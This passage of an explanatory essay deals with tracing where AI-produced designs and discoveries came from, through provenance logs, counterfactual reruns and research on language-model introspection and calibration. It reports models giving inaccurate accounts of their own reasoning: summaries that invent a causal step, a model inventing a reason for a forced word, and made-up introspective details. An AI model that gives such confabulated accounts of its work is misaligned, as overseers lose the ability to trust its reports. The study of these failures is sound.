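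Checking that a proof is correct doesn't show where its ideas came from, either. In September, OpenAI announced that a model had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow. Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had been working on the problem, alleged that the company had accessed their data and used their ideas. Information Age's *Why OpenAI's latest results left mathematicians in shock* (2026) reports that OpenAI denies this. ČT24's *AI vyřešila stovky matematických problémů, tvrdí OpenAI. Vědci protestují* reports that Buckmaster has also said it is unclear whether mathematicians who used such models unknowingly gave them helpful information. ČT24 adds that an independent advisory group had proposed publishing all prompts and reasoning. That would help answer these questions, but Engadget reports that OpenAI didn't release the prompts for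 the October results.

### What can be recovered from a search

A single agent leaves one transcript, but other systems have several components that propose designs, test them and build on the best. *Compositional Machine Design as Program Synthesis with LLMs* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2025) presents such a system for inventing machines in an adaptation of the video game *Besiege*. A language model receives a goal, such as throwing a boulder a long way, and a list of parts, such as wheels, springs and containers. It writes a program that starts from one block and attaches parts one at a time. Each line names the new part, the part and face it attaches to, and its orientation. A simulator then builds the machine, lets it settle and switches on any powered parts on a fixed schedule.

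The most elaborate version of the search has four stages:

1. A "meta-designer" divides the machine into modules. Designers build these one by one, producing several candidates for each, and the software discards any that are invalid.
2. An inspector criticizes the assembled machine before the simulator has run it. Only the first refiner sees this critique.
3. The simulator runs the machine and scores it. Another component summarizes what happened and can request details, such as the position of a block during a given period.
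4. A refiner, which sees the current program, the earlier edits and the simulation results, proposes several new edits. The simulator scores them, and the search continues from the best one.

All these components are language models with different prompts. If the software saves every version along with its parent, its score and the prompt that led to it, anyone can trace the final machine back to its first draft. This lineage shows which component introduced a part and what information that component had.

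Suppose the engineer runs a search like this on the bracket and scores each version by the load it can hold, in newtons, divided by its weight in grams.

| Version | Parent | Change | Score | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | None | Solid arms | 4.0 | Dropped |
| B | None | Hollow arms | 5.0 | Kept |
| C | B | Thinner walls | 3.5 (the arms buckle) | Dropped |
| D | B | Foam inside the arms | 5.5 | Dropped |
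| E | B | Lattice inside the arms | 6.5 | Kept |
| F | E | Thinner walls | 8.0 | Final design |

The lineage of the final design is B, E, F. Another model now reads the whole record and writes a summary: "Thin walls made the arms buckle, so I added a lattice, which then let me thin the walls." These events all happened, but the refiner produced C, D and E by answering the same prompt three separate times, as the refiner in Zhang and colleagues' system does. The run that proposed the lattice therefore didn't have the simulator result showing that the arms in C buckled, and the word "so" describes a reasoning step that no component performed.

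The lattice is in the final design because one run of the refiner proposed it and it scored higher than foam. The scores explain why the search kept the lattice, but not why the refiner proposed it. If the refiner wrote "like bird bones" when it proposed version E, the record supports the summary's claim about where the idea came from. If the phrase first appears in the summary, the model that wrote the summary probably added it.

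### Plans, machines and predictions

Even a plan written before the design can describe it inaccurately. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, models sometimes described a reasonable mechanism and then wrote a program that didn't build it. When the researchers gave other models the reasoning of Gemini 2.5 Pro, their strongest model, the resulting machines came closer to the intended mechanisms and often performed better, but mismatches remained.

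One of Gemini's transcripts shows how much of a design can come from the request. The user asked Gemini for a machine to throw a boulder and told it to use the principle of leverage. Gemini ruled out a trebuchet, partly because it thought it had no hinges, and turned to rubber bands for power. A few notes later, it chose a part called the Rotating Block as a pivot. If Gemini had said that it picked a lever because levers throw well, it would have left out the user's instruction. Gemini also called the plan or core design final four times and kept planning after the first three, so these statements don't show when it made its decisions.

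Zhang and colleagues also compared their agents with 57 non-experts. After a ten-minute video and 20 minutes of practice, each person had up to 90 minutes to build a machine while thinking aloud. The researchers divided the recordings into segments of about 30 seconds, and a language model labelled each one as planning, building, testing or another activity. It then refined the labels, for instance by separating local repairs from replacements of the whole mechanism.

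To compare the two groups, the researchers matched these activities to the agents' components. For example, they matched planning to the meta-designer, and both repairs and redesigns to the refiner. People spent a larger share of their time on testing and refinement, while the agents spent a larger share of their tokens on diagnosis. People often switched between small trials and major redesigns, whereas the agents tended to keep adjusting their initial mechanism. The comparison of shares is rough because the researchers classified people's activity by what they said and did, but classified the agents' text by which component wrote it, so the refiner's text would count as refinement even if it rethought the entire machine.

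According to Zhang and colleagues, people mispredicted how their machines would behave less often than the agents did, but the researchers measured this differently for the two groups. For people, they looked for cases in which someone expected a machine to work, saw it fail and changed their mind. For agents, they looked for words such as "stable" or "success" in the refiner's text, followed by words such as "fail" or "crash" in the inspector's. A comment from the inspector that "the arm is unlikely to fail" could therefore count as evidence of a wrong prediction. The inspector also works without new simulation results, so even when it does criticize a design, it hasn't seen the machine fail.

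It would be fairer to have both people and agents predict a number, such as how far the boulder will fly, before each simulation. These predictions would also help to check accounts. If a model predicts 20 metres and the boulder flies 3, a later explanation that it chose the arm's length because it foresaw the result would be false.

The study also tested how an outside source affects people's ideas. Before building, 29 participants read a design rationale that Gemini had written, but the researchers didn't tell them an AI had written it. These participants mentioned an average of 1.55 types of structure, such as slingshots or ramps, compared with 2.18 for the 28 who didn't read it. Among those who read it, 27.6% mentioned no identifiable type, compared with 3.6% of the others. The researchers decided who saw the rationale, so they have good grounds for attributing these differences to it.

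Influence is harder to establish by observation alone. In a study of software designers, Jackson and colleagues coded why each pair consulted the chatbot, what they said aloud about its reply and what they did next. Such a record can show that an idea appeared in a reply before the designers used it, but not whether they would have thought of it anyway.

### Who found the enzyme system?

This problem is central to a dispute from September 2026. Anthropic's *Claude discovers a novel enzyme system with CRISPR-like repeats* (2026) announced a discovery that Claude had made with "only high-level direction from our scientists". CRISPR is a bacterial defence system that scientists adapted for editing genes.

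According to Anthropic's account in Hindustan Times' *Anthropic unveils discovery of new enzyme system spotted by Claude model*, some 950 Claude agents searched a database of DNA sequences for 21 hours, found more than 200,000 genes for one type of enzyme and picked out 20 for closer study. In viruses that infect bacteria, one agent noticed short, repeated pieces of DNA beside the genes for a known enzyme and an unknown protein. Constantin (2026) writes in *Claude found a CRISPR-like enzyme system, and its job is still unknown* that the agent spotted them "by eye", which presumably means it read the sequence itself instead of running a program to find repeats. Anthropic said its researchers only gave the initial instructions and did the laboratory experiments. Anthropic named the system ART, and nobody yet knows what it does.

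A few days later, The Irish Times' *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026) reported a challenge to this account. A University of Copenhagen researcher said that he and his colleagues had shared their work with Claude, and that Anthropic's discovery matched their findings. Cumhuriyet's *Claude'un keşfettiği açıklanan enzim sistemin arkasındaki gerçek! Enzimi yıllardır çalışan biyolog açıkladı* identifies him as the biologist Mestre. He said that his team had studied the system for four years and regularly used Anthropic's models for three, but had not published its findings. He asked whether Claude had reached the result by its own reasoning or partly with the help of his team's work. Anthropic replied that it knew of no published work describing the system, that it had not trained Claude on users' input, and that its molecular biology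 team had no access to records of that input.

Both sides could be mostly right. The Copenhagen team could have found the system first and described it to Claude, and the agents could still have found it independently, because the repeats were in the database they searched. More experiments on the enzyme would show what it does, but not who found the system first or whether the agents found it independently. Different records are relevant to each of those two claims.

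| Claim | Records that would help to decide it |
|---|---|
| The agents chose their leads without human help | The initial instructions, any messages from staff during the 21 hours, and the agents' logs of how they chose the 20 candidates |
| The Copenhagen team already knew of the system | Dated notebooks, sequences and drafts |
| The team told Claude about it | The team's dated conversations with Claude |
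| Training on those conversations didn't influence the agents | The account's data settings, and the contents and end date of the training data for the model that ran the search |
| Nobody passed the findings to the agents another way | Access logs for the conversations, and everything the agents received or looked up |

Comparing dates could answer part of the question. If the team first mentioned the system to Claude after the model's training data ended, the agents can't have learned of that conversation through training.

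Anthropic could also repeat the search with an earlier version of Claude whose training data ended before the first relevant conversation. If that version also found the repeats, the conversations weren't needed for the discovery. A failure would be harder to interpret, because the earlier model may be less capable or the agents may have been unlucky.

Luck could matter a lot in a search like this. Suppose each of the 950 agents independently had a 1 in 1,000 chance of noticing the repeats. The chance that at least one would notice them is 1 − 0.999⁹⁵⁰, or about 61%, so nearly four in ten identical searches would miss them. A rerun with only 20 agents would find them about 2% of the time. Researchers would have to run the whole search several times, with both versions of the model, before they could conclude much from a failure to find the repeats.

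### Removing the suspected source

The engineer has a better chance of tracing her lattice because she controls the process. Before the agent starts, she sets up a log to save her brief, the model's version and settings, every prompt and reply, every page the agent opens, and every draft with its score and the draft it was based on. She asks the agent for its account only after the design is finished, and she doesn't show the account to the person who will read the log.

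That person looks for where each feature of the design first appears. A lattice may first appear as a "truss" or "honeycomb", or as a criss-cross pattern in a drawing, so searching for the word "lattice" isn't enough. The search should also include the brief and everything the agent read. Suppose the agent opened an article on lightweight structures, with a paragraph about bird bones, and wrote "lattice" soon afterwards. The timing fits the agent's account, but the article may have had no effect.

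To find out, the engineer copies the session as it stood before the agent opened the article. She lets the agent continue 20 times with the original article and 20 times with the paragraph about bird bones replaced by one of similar length on another subject. Suppose 17 of the first 20 brackets have a lattice, and 6 of the second 20 do. If the paragraph never prevents a lattice, it accounts for about 11 of the 17, so the chance that the original lattice depended on it is about 65%.

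If the numbers had been 17 and 16, the paragraph would have made little difference. The agent could still have taken the idea from the paragraph in the original run, but it would probably have come up with the idea anyway.

The reruns also show how often the agent takes the same route. Suppose the agent tried foam before choosing the lattice in 12 of the 17 runs, and went straight to the lattice in the other 5. If the original log shows that it went straight to the lattice, but its account includes a failed attempt with foam, the account describes what the agent usually does and is wrong about this bracket. Even an account that describes the usual route correctly could be no more accurate than an outsider's guess.

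Finally, in every rerun, she asks the agent how it arrived at the design and compares each claim with that run's log. If the agent credits bird bones just as often when it hasn't seen the paragraph, its account doesn't depend on having read the paragraph. The account could still be true, because the agent could have learned about bird bones in training.

### What the logs miss

Bird bones are a common example in writing about light structures, so the model has probably read about them many times. Removing the paragraph leaves that knowledge in place. To test that knowledge's influence properly, someone would have to train another model without any text that links bird bones to engineering, which is far beyond the engineer's means. Developers can search their training data instead. If they find a passage about bird bones and brackets, the model could have learned the idea from it, but it may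 not have used the idea here. If they find nothing, they may still have missed a paraphrase.

The source of a design can be missing from the log of the session that produced it. Zhang and colleagues first trained a smaller model, Qwen2.5-14B, on 9,982 machines that Gemini had designed, together with Gemini's reasoning. They then rewarded it for machines that performed well in the simulator. This second stage mostly improved details such as the positions of supports and kept the same basic mechanisms. A catapult from this model may therefore use a mechanism that came from Gemini, even though Gemini wouldn't appear in a log of the design session.

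Logs also don't record choices that the model makes inside a forward pass. Researchers with access to the activations could test whether a representation of bird bones contributed to such a choice, but they still wouldn't know which training text led the model to connect bird bones with lattices.

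## Testing whether a system detects its own internal states

If the bracket model considered solid arms and dropped the idea before writing anything down, it can tell the engineer so only if it can detect some of its own activations and put them into words. In people, this ability is called introspection. Researchers use the same word for language models, and they have inherited an old disagreement about what introspection requires.

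### What a report needs besides being right

Lindsey (2026), in *Emergent Introspective Awareness in Large Language Models*, sets four conditions for introspective awareness. The first two are accuracy and grounding, which Atkinson and colleagues also distinguish. The third, internality, requires the state to influence the report inside the model, without passing through text the model has already written. A model that has just written three paragraphs about the sea does not meet this condition if it rereads them to infer that it is thinking about the sea, an inference any other reader could make.

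The fourth condition is that the model must register that it is in a state before describing that state. Suppose someone alters a model's activations so that it tends to say "love", then asks what it is thinking about. The model begins "I am thinking about" and then says "love" because of the alteration. Its answer is true and was caused by the altered state, but the model need not have noticed anything. Lindsey therefore asks models whether they notice an unexpected thought, because a tendency to say "love" doesn't by itself produce a "yes". He considers this only indirect evidence for the fourth condition.

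Comsa and Shanahan (2025), in *Does It Make Sense to Speak of Introspection in Large Language Models?*, ask for much less. On their "lightweight" definition, a self-report is introspective if it accurately describes an internal state and a causal process links the two. Their example is a model that writes a sentence about elephants, then judges from the sentence whether its temperature is high or low. (Temperature is the setting that controls how randomly the software picks each token.)

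Song, Lederman and colleagues (*Privileged Self-Access Matters for Introspection in AI*, 2025) object that this would count too much as introspection. An experimenter could take a sleeping woman's temperature and show her the thermometer when she wakes. She would correctly report a fever, and the fever would have caused the reading, but she would have learned of it only from the thermometer. Song and colleagues therefore require privileged access, meaning information that an outsider lacks. *In-Context Neurofeedback* (2026) gives hunger as an everyday example, since people know they are hungry without observing their own behaviour.

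To test the elephant example, Song and colleagues asked four GPT and Gemini models for factual, plain or "crazy" sentences at temperatures from 0 to 2. The models nearly always reported a high temperature after a crazy sentence and a low one after a factual sentence, whatever the real setting was. They judged the temperature of their own sentences no more accurately than other models did, and neither they nor the other models did better than chance.

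Song and colleagues propose an even stricter definition, which requires the process to be more reliable than any that an outsider could run with the same amount of computation or less. Under this definition, a model could stop introspecting without changing if someone invented an equally reliable way to read its activations that used no more computation.

Philosophers disagree about people in a similar way. Singh, Linzen and Ravfogel (2026), in *Can LLMs Introspect?*, describe two kinds of view. In the first, a system knows its states by representing them, either through an inner sense that scans them or through thoughts about them. In the second, it learns about them indirectly, for example by reasoning about itself as it would about someone else, or by considering whether rain is coming to find out whether it believes that rain is coming. Language models could meet the second standard fairly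 easily, so most of the dispute is about the first.

The engineer needs less than the first family requires. If the model's report follows the real cause of the lattice, she doesn't need the model to represent that cause as its own. She still needs grounding and internality. Privileged access also matters to her, because without it she could get the same answer by showing the drawing to another model.

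### Predicting its own answers

One test for privileged access is whether a model can predict its own behavior better than others can. In *Looking Inward*, Binder, Chua and colleagues (2024) asked models questions such as what the second character of their reply would be if asked to complete "Near the summits of Mount". A model that would write "Fuji" should answer "u". The researchers didn't let the models write out any reasoning.

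Models were poor at predicting their own behaviour without training, so Binder and colleagues trained each one on 30,000 examples of its own behaviour. They then trained a second model on the same number of examples of the first model's behaviour, and tested both on new kinds of prompt. Llama 3.1 70B predicted itself correctly 48.5% of the time, while GPT-4o, generally the more capable model, predicted Llama correctly 31.8% of the time. GPT-4o also predicted itself better (49.4%) than Llama predicted it (36.6%).

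In a second experiment, the researchers trained GPT-4o on 1,000 answers from a Claude model, which changed its behaviour. The training included no questions about GPT-4o itself. On prompts where its answer had changed, GPT-4o's predictions of its own behaviour matched the new behaviour 35.4% of the time and the old behaviour 21.7% of the time. The predictions had therefore partly shifted with the behaviour, as grounded predictions should.

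Binder and colleagues suspect that the model simulates its answer by processing the imagined prompt as usual, arriving at "Fuji" internally and reading off the second letter. This would explain why the models failed on long outputs. They did no better than guessing the most common answer when predicting the length of a reply or the name of the main character in a story they would write.

A simulated answer is inside information, so using it can count as privileged access. But Singh and colleagues point out that a model can find the second letter of "Fuji" without representing anything about itself. Lindsey prefers to call this kind of self-prediction self-modelling. Such a prediction also doesn't answer the engineer's question, since a model might predict that it would choose a lattice without knowing why. Llama's advantage in predicting its own behaviour disappeared when researchers tested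 something closer to her question, whether being asked "Are you sure?" would make it change its answer. Llama was right 74.5% of the time, and GPT-4o, trained on Llama's behaviour, was right 76.5% of the time.

The comparison has another weakness. Any model resembles itself more than it resembles another model, so it could predict itself better just by knowing what it finds natural. Song, Mahowald and Hu (2025), in *Language Models Fail to Introspect About Their Knowledge of Language*, controlled for this with 21 open models, some of which differed only in the random numbers their training started from. The researchers used pairs of sentences, one grammatical and one not, and measured each model's preference in two ways:

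direct preference = log P(sentence 1) − log P(sentence 2)

prompted preference = log P("1") − log P("2"), when asked which sentence is better

Prompted preferences were averaged over both orders of the sentences. If a model consults its own probabilities when it answers, its prompted preferences should match its own direct preferences better than they match a near-twin's. Suppose they correlate at 0.40 with its own, 0.39 with its twin's and 0.25 with an unrelated model's. An experimenter who compared the model only with the unrelated one would see an advantage of 0.15 and might attribute it to introspection, although the model's similarity to itself and its twin explains nearly all of it.

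Song and colleagues found that models had no advantage in matching themselves beyond what similarity between models would explain. On 294 pairs that the models didn't all judge alike, a model's match with itself was not significantly different from its match with a twin or another model from the same family. Only its match with unrelated models differed. There was a similar hint in the earlier experiments on trained explanations, where a closely related Llama described a model's features as well as the model itself did.

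This doesn't refute the findings of Binder and colleagues, whose models had special training and answered different questions. But Llama and GPT-4o are unrelated, so similarity could account for much of the models' advantage in predicting their own behaviour. The experiment with changed behaviour is better evidence, because the old and new versions of GPT-4o were nearly identical.

### Planting a thought

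In self-prediction, the experimenter doesn't know which internal state the answer depends on. Concept injection, the method behind the earlier experiment with "cats", solves this by putting a known state there. Lindsey did it as follows:

1. He asked a model to tell him about a word, such as "bread", and recorded its activations just before it replied. He subtracted the average activations for other words, which left a list of numbers that represents bread.
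2. In a new conversation, he explained that a researcher could inject "thoughts" into the model's activations, and asked whether it detected one and what it was about.
3. While the model processed the question and replied, he added the bread numbers at one layer.
4. He repeated the question without adding anything, to count false alarms.

The third step is a simple sum:

altered activations = activations + strength × concept

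A reply counted as a success only if it was coherent, claimed to detect a thought, named the right concept, and made the claim before mentioning the concept's word. The order matters because an injected concept tends to show up in what a model writes, and the model can then detect it by reading its own text. In one failed trial, Claude Opus 4.1 denied detecting anything, wrote "amphitheaters" where it made no sense, and then changed its mind because it noticed the odd sentence, which any reader could have done.

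Opus 4 and 4.1 did best. In trials using 50 words, Opus 4.1 succeeded about 20% of the time at the most effective injection strength and layer, which was about two-thirds of the way through the model. Weaker injections often went unnoticed, and very strong ones made the model ramble about the concept or write nonsense. The Claude models in public use gave no false alarms in 100 trials without an injection. If the true rate were 3%, there would still be about a 5% chance of seeing none (0.97¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.05), so false alarms must be rare but could still happen.

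A model might also answer "yes" more often because an injection disturbs it. Lindsey checked this by injecting the same concepts while asking unrelated questions to which the model normally says no, and the number of yes answers didn't rise. But the result depended heavily on the explanation in the prompt. When he asked only "Are you experiencing anything unusual?", injections raised the rate of yes answers from 20% to 42%, but just two of the 50 replies suggested that the model had noticed the concept.

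*Detecting the Disturbance* (2025) shows why it is essential to check whether an injection makes the model more likely to say yes to any question. In one of its tests, the model appeared to detect strong injections at the very start of the network with 97.3% accuracy. Without an injection, its score for "YES" was 3.96 points below its score for "NO". An injection that added 5 points to "YES" regardless of the question would therefore change the answer to "YES", which would be counted as a detection. The paper concludes that a general shift toward "YES" explained the whole effect.

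Successful replies include details that a test cannot confirm. Opus 4.1 described injected concepts as standing out unnaturally or arriving like a whisper. Lindsey considers only the detection and the concept's name verified, and warns that the model may have made up the rest.

### Disowning a forced word

Lindsey also tested whether models use internal information when nobody mentions injected thoughts. Developers can write the beginning of a model's reply, and the model continues as if it had written those words itself. Lindsey showed Opus 4.1 a sentence, asked which word came to mind, and wrote an unrelated word, such as "bread", as its reply. When he then asked whether it had meant to say that, it usually called the word an accident.

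The model could have reached this answer just by rereading the text, since bread had nothing to do with the sentence. So he repeated the test, this time injecting "bread" into the model's activations for the sentence, before the forced reply. The text was the same, but the model now accepted the word as intended more often. It also invented a reason why bread had come to mind.

Injecting "bread" had a greater effect than injecting a random other word, but injecting it only after the forced reply had no similar effect. The model must therefore have used activations from before the reply. The effect was strongest when he injected the word at a layer slightly past the middle of the network. The layer that had worked best for detecting injected thoughts had no effect, so the two abilities probably depend on different mechanisms.

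The bracket model could likewise be right that it meant to use a lattice and still invent the reason.

### Noticing something without knowing what

Lederman and Mahowald (2026), in *Emergent Introspection in AI is Content-Agnostic*, repeated the injection experiment on two very large open models with 821 concepts. Among coherent replies, Qwen3-235B detected injections at most 53.9% of the time and named the right concept at most 13.9% of the time, with the two peaks at different layers. For Llama 3.1 405B, the highest rates were 31.7% and 12.9%. Neither model reported an injection when there was none, in 30 trials for Qwen and 50 for Llama, though 30 trials are too few to rule out a false-alarm rate of almost 10%.

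Even when the model names the injected thought correctly, it may not have done so by inspecting the thought. The injection continues while the model replies, and it makes the injected word more likely in any sentence. Once the model has written "Yes, it's about", it may say "bread" for that reason alone.

The wrong guesses support this explanation. Of 4,733 wrong names that Qwen gave, 74.8% were "apple", which was also Llama's most common mistake, at 21.3%. The other wrong guesses tended to be concrete, pleasant, everyday words, whatever the researchers had injected. If the models had a vague sense of the content, they should have produced near misses, such as "flour" for "bread".

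Two further experiments changed naming much more than detection. In the first, Lederman and Mahowald replaced the model's opening reply, "Ok", with the concept word. This raised Qwen's naming rate by up to 17.7 percentage points and its detection rate by up to 11.4, while false alarms stayed at zero. In the second, they stopped the injection before the model began to reply, and correct naming dropped sharply. They conclude that the models detect that something is unusual, then work out or guess what it was by other means. They compare this with Nisbett and Wilson's view that people may sense that something happened and make up the details afterwards.

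Some of the detection is also doubtful. At many layers, Qwen was as likely to report an injection in another model as in itself. At a setting where it did distinguish the two, it still claimed 29% of the time to feel as though it had hands. In 16.3% of coherent replies, it agreed that Donald Trump was injecting thoughts into a cow. It reported its own injections more often than it made either of these absurd claims, so a readiness to agree doesn't fully explain the detections. But the 53.9% figure comes from the same layer as those claims and is probably somewhat inflated.

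### From an internal signal to an answer

A model may also detect more than it reports. Researchers can apply a model's final scoring step to its middle layers to see which answer it would give if it stopped there. *Latent Introspection* (2026) reports that signs of detection appear in the middle layers and fall sharply in the last ones. Lederman and Mahowald found the same pattern in trials where their models answered "no". In the middle layers, the ratio of "yes" to "no" was often 10 to 1,000 times higher than without an injection, then fell towards the last layers.

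*Latent Introspection* considers three explanations but tests none of them. Developers may have trained models not to claim unusual abilities, claims of introspection may be rare in the text models learn from, or the question may be so unfamiliar that models answer "no" by default. In any case, a "no" from the bracket model is weak evidence that there was nothing to detect.

In *A Mechanistic Study of Language Model Introspection* (September 2026), Zou, Sun and colleagues examined which parts of a model produce its answer when it is asked about a change to its internal state. They gave three small models a text with ten labelled words, injected a concept at one of these words or at none, and asked the model for that word's label or "none". They looked only at the first token of the answer, so the model couldn't use earlier parts of its own reply.

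| Model | Right position, with an injection | False alarms, without one |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B | 66% | 12% |
| Qwen3-4B | 54% | 11% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 44% | 37% |

A random guess among the ten positions would be right 10% of the time. These averages cover six sets of labels, and the results differed widely between sets. With digits in shuffled order, Llama reported an injection in 87% of the trials without one, so its correct answers there are weak evidence of detection. The researchers had also kept only the 300 concepts that each model located best in earlier trials. Still, such small models could hardly have done this well by guessing. The multiple-choice format may have helped them.

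Zou and colleagues then replaced the outputs of selected attention heads with outputs from another run. A set of 32 "gate heads" in the middle layers, about 3% to 4% of each model's total, affected whether the model reported a change. One or two "router heads" in a later layer affected which position it gave. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at one word and the router heads' outputs came from a run with an injection at another, the model usually named the second word. When the gate heads' outputs came from a run without an injection, the model was more likely to answer "none", even though the router heads' outputs still carried the position.

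The model can therefore have information about where a change happened and still report that nothing changed. This agrees with Lederman and Mahowald's evidence that noticing a change and describing it are partly separate, although finding where a change happened is easier than identifying a thought.

### Could the model have answered without looking inside?

Singh and colleagues ask whether experiments like these show introspection, and they test two kinds with new controls. In the first kind, a model predicts labels that researchers derived from its activations. In an experiment by Ji-An and colleagues, a model read sentences such as "I told my baby I loved her when she cried". The researchers trained a classifier to recognize ethical violations from the model's activations, and used the classifier's scores to sort the sentences into two groups. They then showed the model sentences labelled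 by group and asked it to label new ones. The model did well, and the researchers took this as evidence that it could monitor its activations.

But the model could have told the groups apart from the text alone, because one group described bad behaviour. Singh and colleagues therefore shuffled the ethical labels before training the classifier. The classifier's scores still came from a real pattern in the activations, but they no longer matched anything obvious in the sentences. The model's accuracy fell almost to what it would have got by always choosing the more common group.

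The shuffled pattern may be one that no part of the model uses, so this control alone doesn't show how the model succeeded before. A second comparison comes from another version of the experiment, where the groups were based on the direction in which the activations varied most. Singh and colleagues trained simple classifiers to predict these groups from the sentences' embeddings, the numbers a model assigns to tokens before any layer has processed them. The classifiers did at least as well as the model.

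They applied the same idea to a study by Steinmetz Yalon and colleagues, in which models had to predict how strongly they held one of two conflicting beliefs, for instance that the capital of France is Paris or that it is Rome. For Gemma-3-27B, a classifier given only the embeddings of "Paris" and "Rome" was right about the true belief 55% of the time, while the model itself was right 48% of the time. Like the readers in Nisbett and Wilson's study, the model did no better than an outsider with no access to its internal states. It may still have used its activations, but these results are not evidence that it did.

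The second control concerns injected thoughts. In Lindsey's design, something is odd in exactly the trials where someone altered the model's activations, so a model could answer correctly by noticing only that something is odd. Singh and colleagues added a "gaslight" condition, in which they left the activations alone and put the concept in the prompt, with more than a dozen lines such as "You can't stop thinking about poetry".

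When the models could answer only that a thought had been injected or that nothing had happened, they often called these trials injections. Gemma-3-27B did so in 48.5% of them, compared with only 10.9% of trials with a real injection. The researchers then offered a third answer, that someone had manipulated the prompt. With one version of the question, Llama 3.1 70B answered as follows:

| What the researchers did | "Nothing" | "Injected thought" | "Manipulated prompt" |
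|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 66.1% | 11.7% | 22.3% |
| Injected a concept | 21.5% | 40.2% | 37.6% |
| Wrote the concept into the prompt | 55.0% | 17.3% | 27.7% |

Llama clearly reacted to the injections. It reported some kind of manipulation in 78% of the trials with an injection, compared with 34% of the trials with no manipulation. But it could hardly distinguish an injected concept from one in the prompt. When it reported a manipulation, it called it an injection 52% of the time if there had been an injection and 38% of the time if the concept was in the prompt. The rates also varied widely between concepts.

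This control has weaknesses of its own. In 55% of the trials with a manipulated prompt, Llama said that nothing had happened, although the prompt contained the evidence. It may have misunderstood the task, in which case its failure is weaker evidence about its access to its activations. The researchers also got their best results for Llama by injecting at layer 2 of 80, where the change may resemble a different input word more than a thought. Lindsey's best results came from much later layers of Claude models. Outsiders can't alter those models, so nobody has run this control on them.

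### What survives the controls

Given the controls, a model's ability to predict labels derived from its activations no longer counts as evidence that it has access to them. The controls also weaken the claim that a model reporting an injected thought recognizes that its activations have been altered. In the open models that Singh and colleagues tested, a general sensitivity to anything unusual would explain the reports.

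Injection experiments can still support a narrower claim, that a model used information from inside itself. An injection leaves the text unchanged, so a model that detects one without false alarms, and before writing anything odd, can't have learned of it from the text. Singh and colleagues accept that the design guarantees privileged access in this sense, but they dispute that the model represents its own state. They point out that a rule that printed "my activations were altered" whenever the activations became unusually large would often be right, without monitoring anything as a state of its own.

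Zou and colleagues reply that detecting an anomaly can be a form of introspection. Under Lindsey's conditions, it counts if the report is grounded, depends on internal information and isn't a direct translation of the change into an answer. They also argue that the size of the change alone can't explain their results, because when they replaced the concepts with random changes of the same size, the models located the random changes less often than chance.

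The two sides mostly agree about what the models did but disagree about what to call it. Singh and colleagues say that even a model that passed their three-way test might not represent its states as its own. They would be more convinced if the same internal signal appeared for many kinds of abnormal processing, and if the model used it for something besides the report, such as hedging its answers. For the engineer, the more serious problem is that in all these injection experiments, researchers ask the model about something they inserted, which isn't part of its normal processing.

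### From a planted thought to an ordinary step

The intermediate steps of ordinary reasoning fit their context, so a detector of unusual activity has nothing unusual to respond to. One example is the 21 that a model computes when it works out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7. The engineer also wants to know what the steps were, what order they came in and which of them led to the lattice. Noticing a disturbance does not provide this information, and the models were worst at saying what the thought was about, which is the task closest to her questions.

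The mechanisms may overlap, though. *Interventional Training Reduces Causal Bypass in In-Context Introspection* (2026) found moderate transfer from the attention heads that help a model report a planted change to those that help it report its own ordinary signals. Those ordinary signals were chosen because researchers can easily verify what causes the report, but they are much lower-level than a reason for choosing a lattice.

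There is still no test in which researchers change an ordinary step, keep the text and the answer the same, and check whether the model's account changes. The spider question could be adapted for this. Suppose a model is asked whether the animal that spins webs has an even number of legs. If researchers replace "spider" with "ant" in its activations, the answer should still be yes, because spiders have eight legs and ants have six. The researchers then stop the intervention and ask which animal the model used. If it rereads the question to find out, it will answer "spider". If it answers "ant", its report may reflect the step it took, since the text points to a spider.

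Researchers would also have to ask the system to name any animal. If it says "ant" just as often in answer to that question, the altered activations are only making it more likely to say the word, as they may have done with "bread". The same test for the bracket would need two runs with identical text and drawings, one in which the risk of buckling led the system to the lattice and one in which bird bones did.

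## Scoring whether a system knows how well its reasoning is going

Even a model that can't report why it chose a lattice could help the engineer by estimating how likely the bracket is to hold, so that she could test the doubtful designs first. It would help more if it also detected its mistakes partway through and stopped for her input when needed. Researchers can score these abilities without settling what counts as introspection, because they only have to compare the model's predictions with what happens.

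### Calibration and discrimination

Confidence is calibrated if it matches the success rate. If a model gives each of 100 brackets an 80% chance of holding, about 80 should hold. *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models* (2026) defines the standard measure of how far a model falls short, the expected calibration error (ECE). In practice, researchers sort the answers into bins by confidence and calculate:

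ECE = sum over bins of (share of answers in the bin) × |success rate − average confidence|

Discrimination means that right answers get higher confidence than wrong ones. Its usual score is AUROC, short for "area under the receiver operating characteristic curve". It equals the chance that a random right answer outranks a random wrong one, counting ties as half:

AUROC = P(right answer has higher confidence) + ½ × P(tie)

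A score of 0.5 is no better than chance, and 1 is perfect.

Suppose a model answers 100 questions. It assigns 90% confidence to 50 answers, of which 40 are right, and 60% confidence to the other 50, of which 30 are right. Accuracy is 80% in the first group, 10 points below the model's confidence, and 60% in the second, equal to its confidence. Each group contains half the answers, so the expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.5 × 0.10 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.05.

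For the AUROC, the 70 right answers and 30 wrong ones make 2,100 pairs. The right answer has higher confidence in 40 × 20 = 800 of them, and the two tie in 40 × 10 + 30 × 20 = 1,000. Each tie counts as half, so the AUROC is (800 + 500) ÷ 2,100, or about 0.62. This model is fairly well calibrated but not very good at telling its right answers from its wrong ones.

Two other models with the same 70 right answers show how much the results can differ from one measure to another. The table adds the Brier score, the average of (confidence − outcome)², where the outcome is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. A lower score is better.

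| Confidence the model gives | ECE | AUROC | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% or 60%, as above | 0.05 | 0.62 | 0.205 |
| 70% for every answer | 0 | 0.50 | 0.210 |
| 20% for right answers, 10% for wrong ones | 0.59 | 1 | 0.451 |

The second model is perfectly calibrated but can't help the engineer choose which brackets to check. The third would be ideal for that, although its numbers are far too low. Its problem is also easier to fix, because she can learn from past results that "20%" means the bracket will hold. Rescaling can't fix the second model's problem, because it can't separate answers that the model gave the same number.

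### Confidence in a single answer

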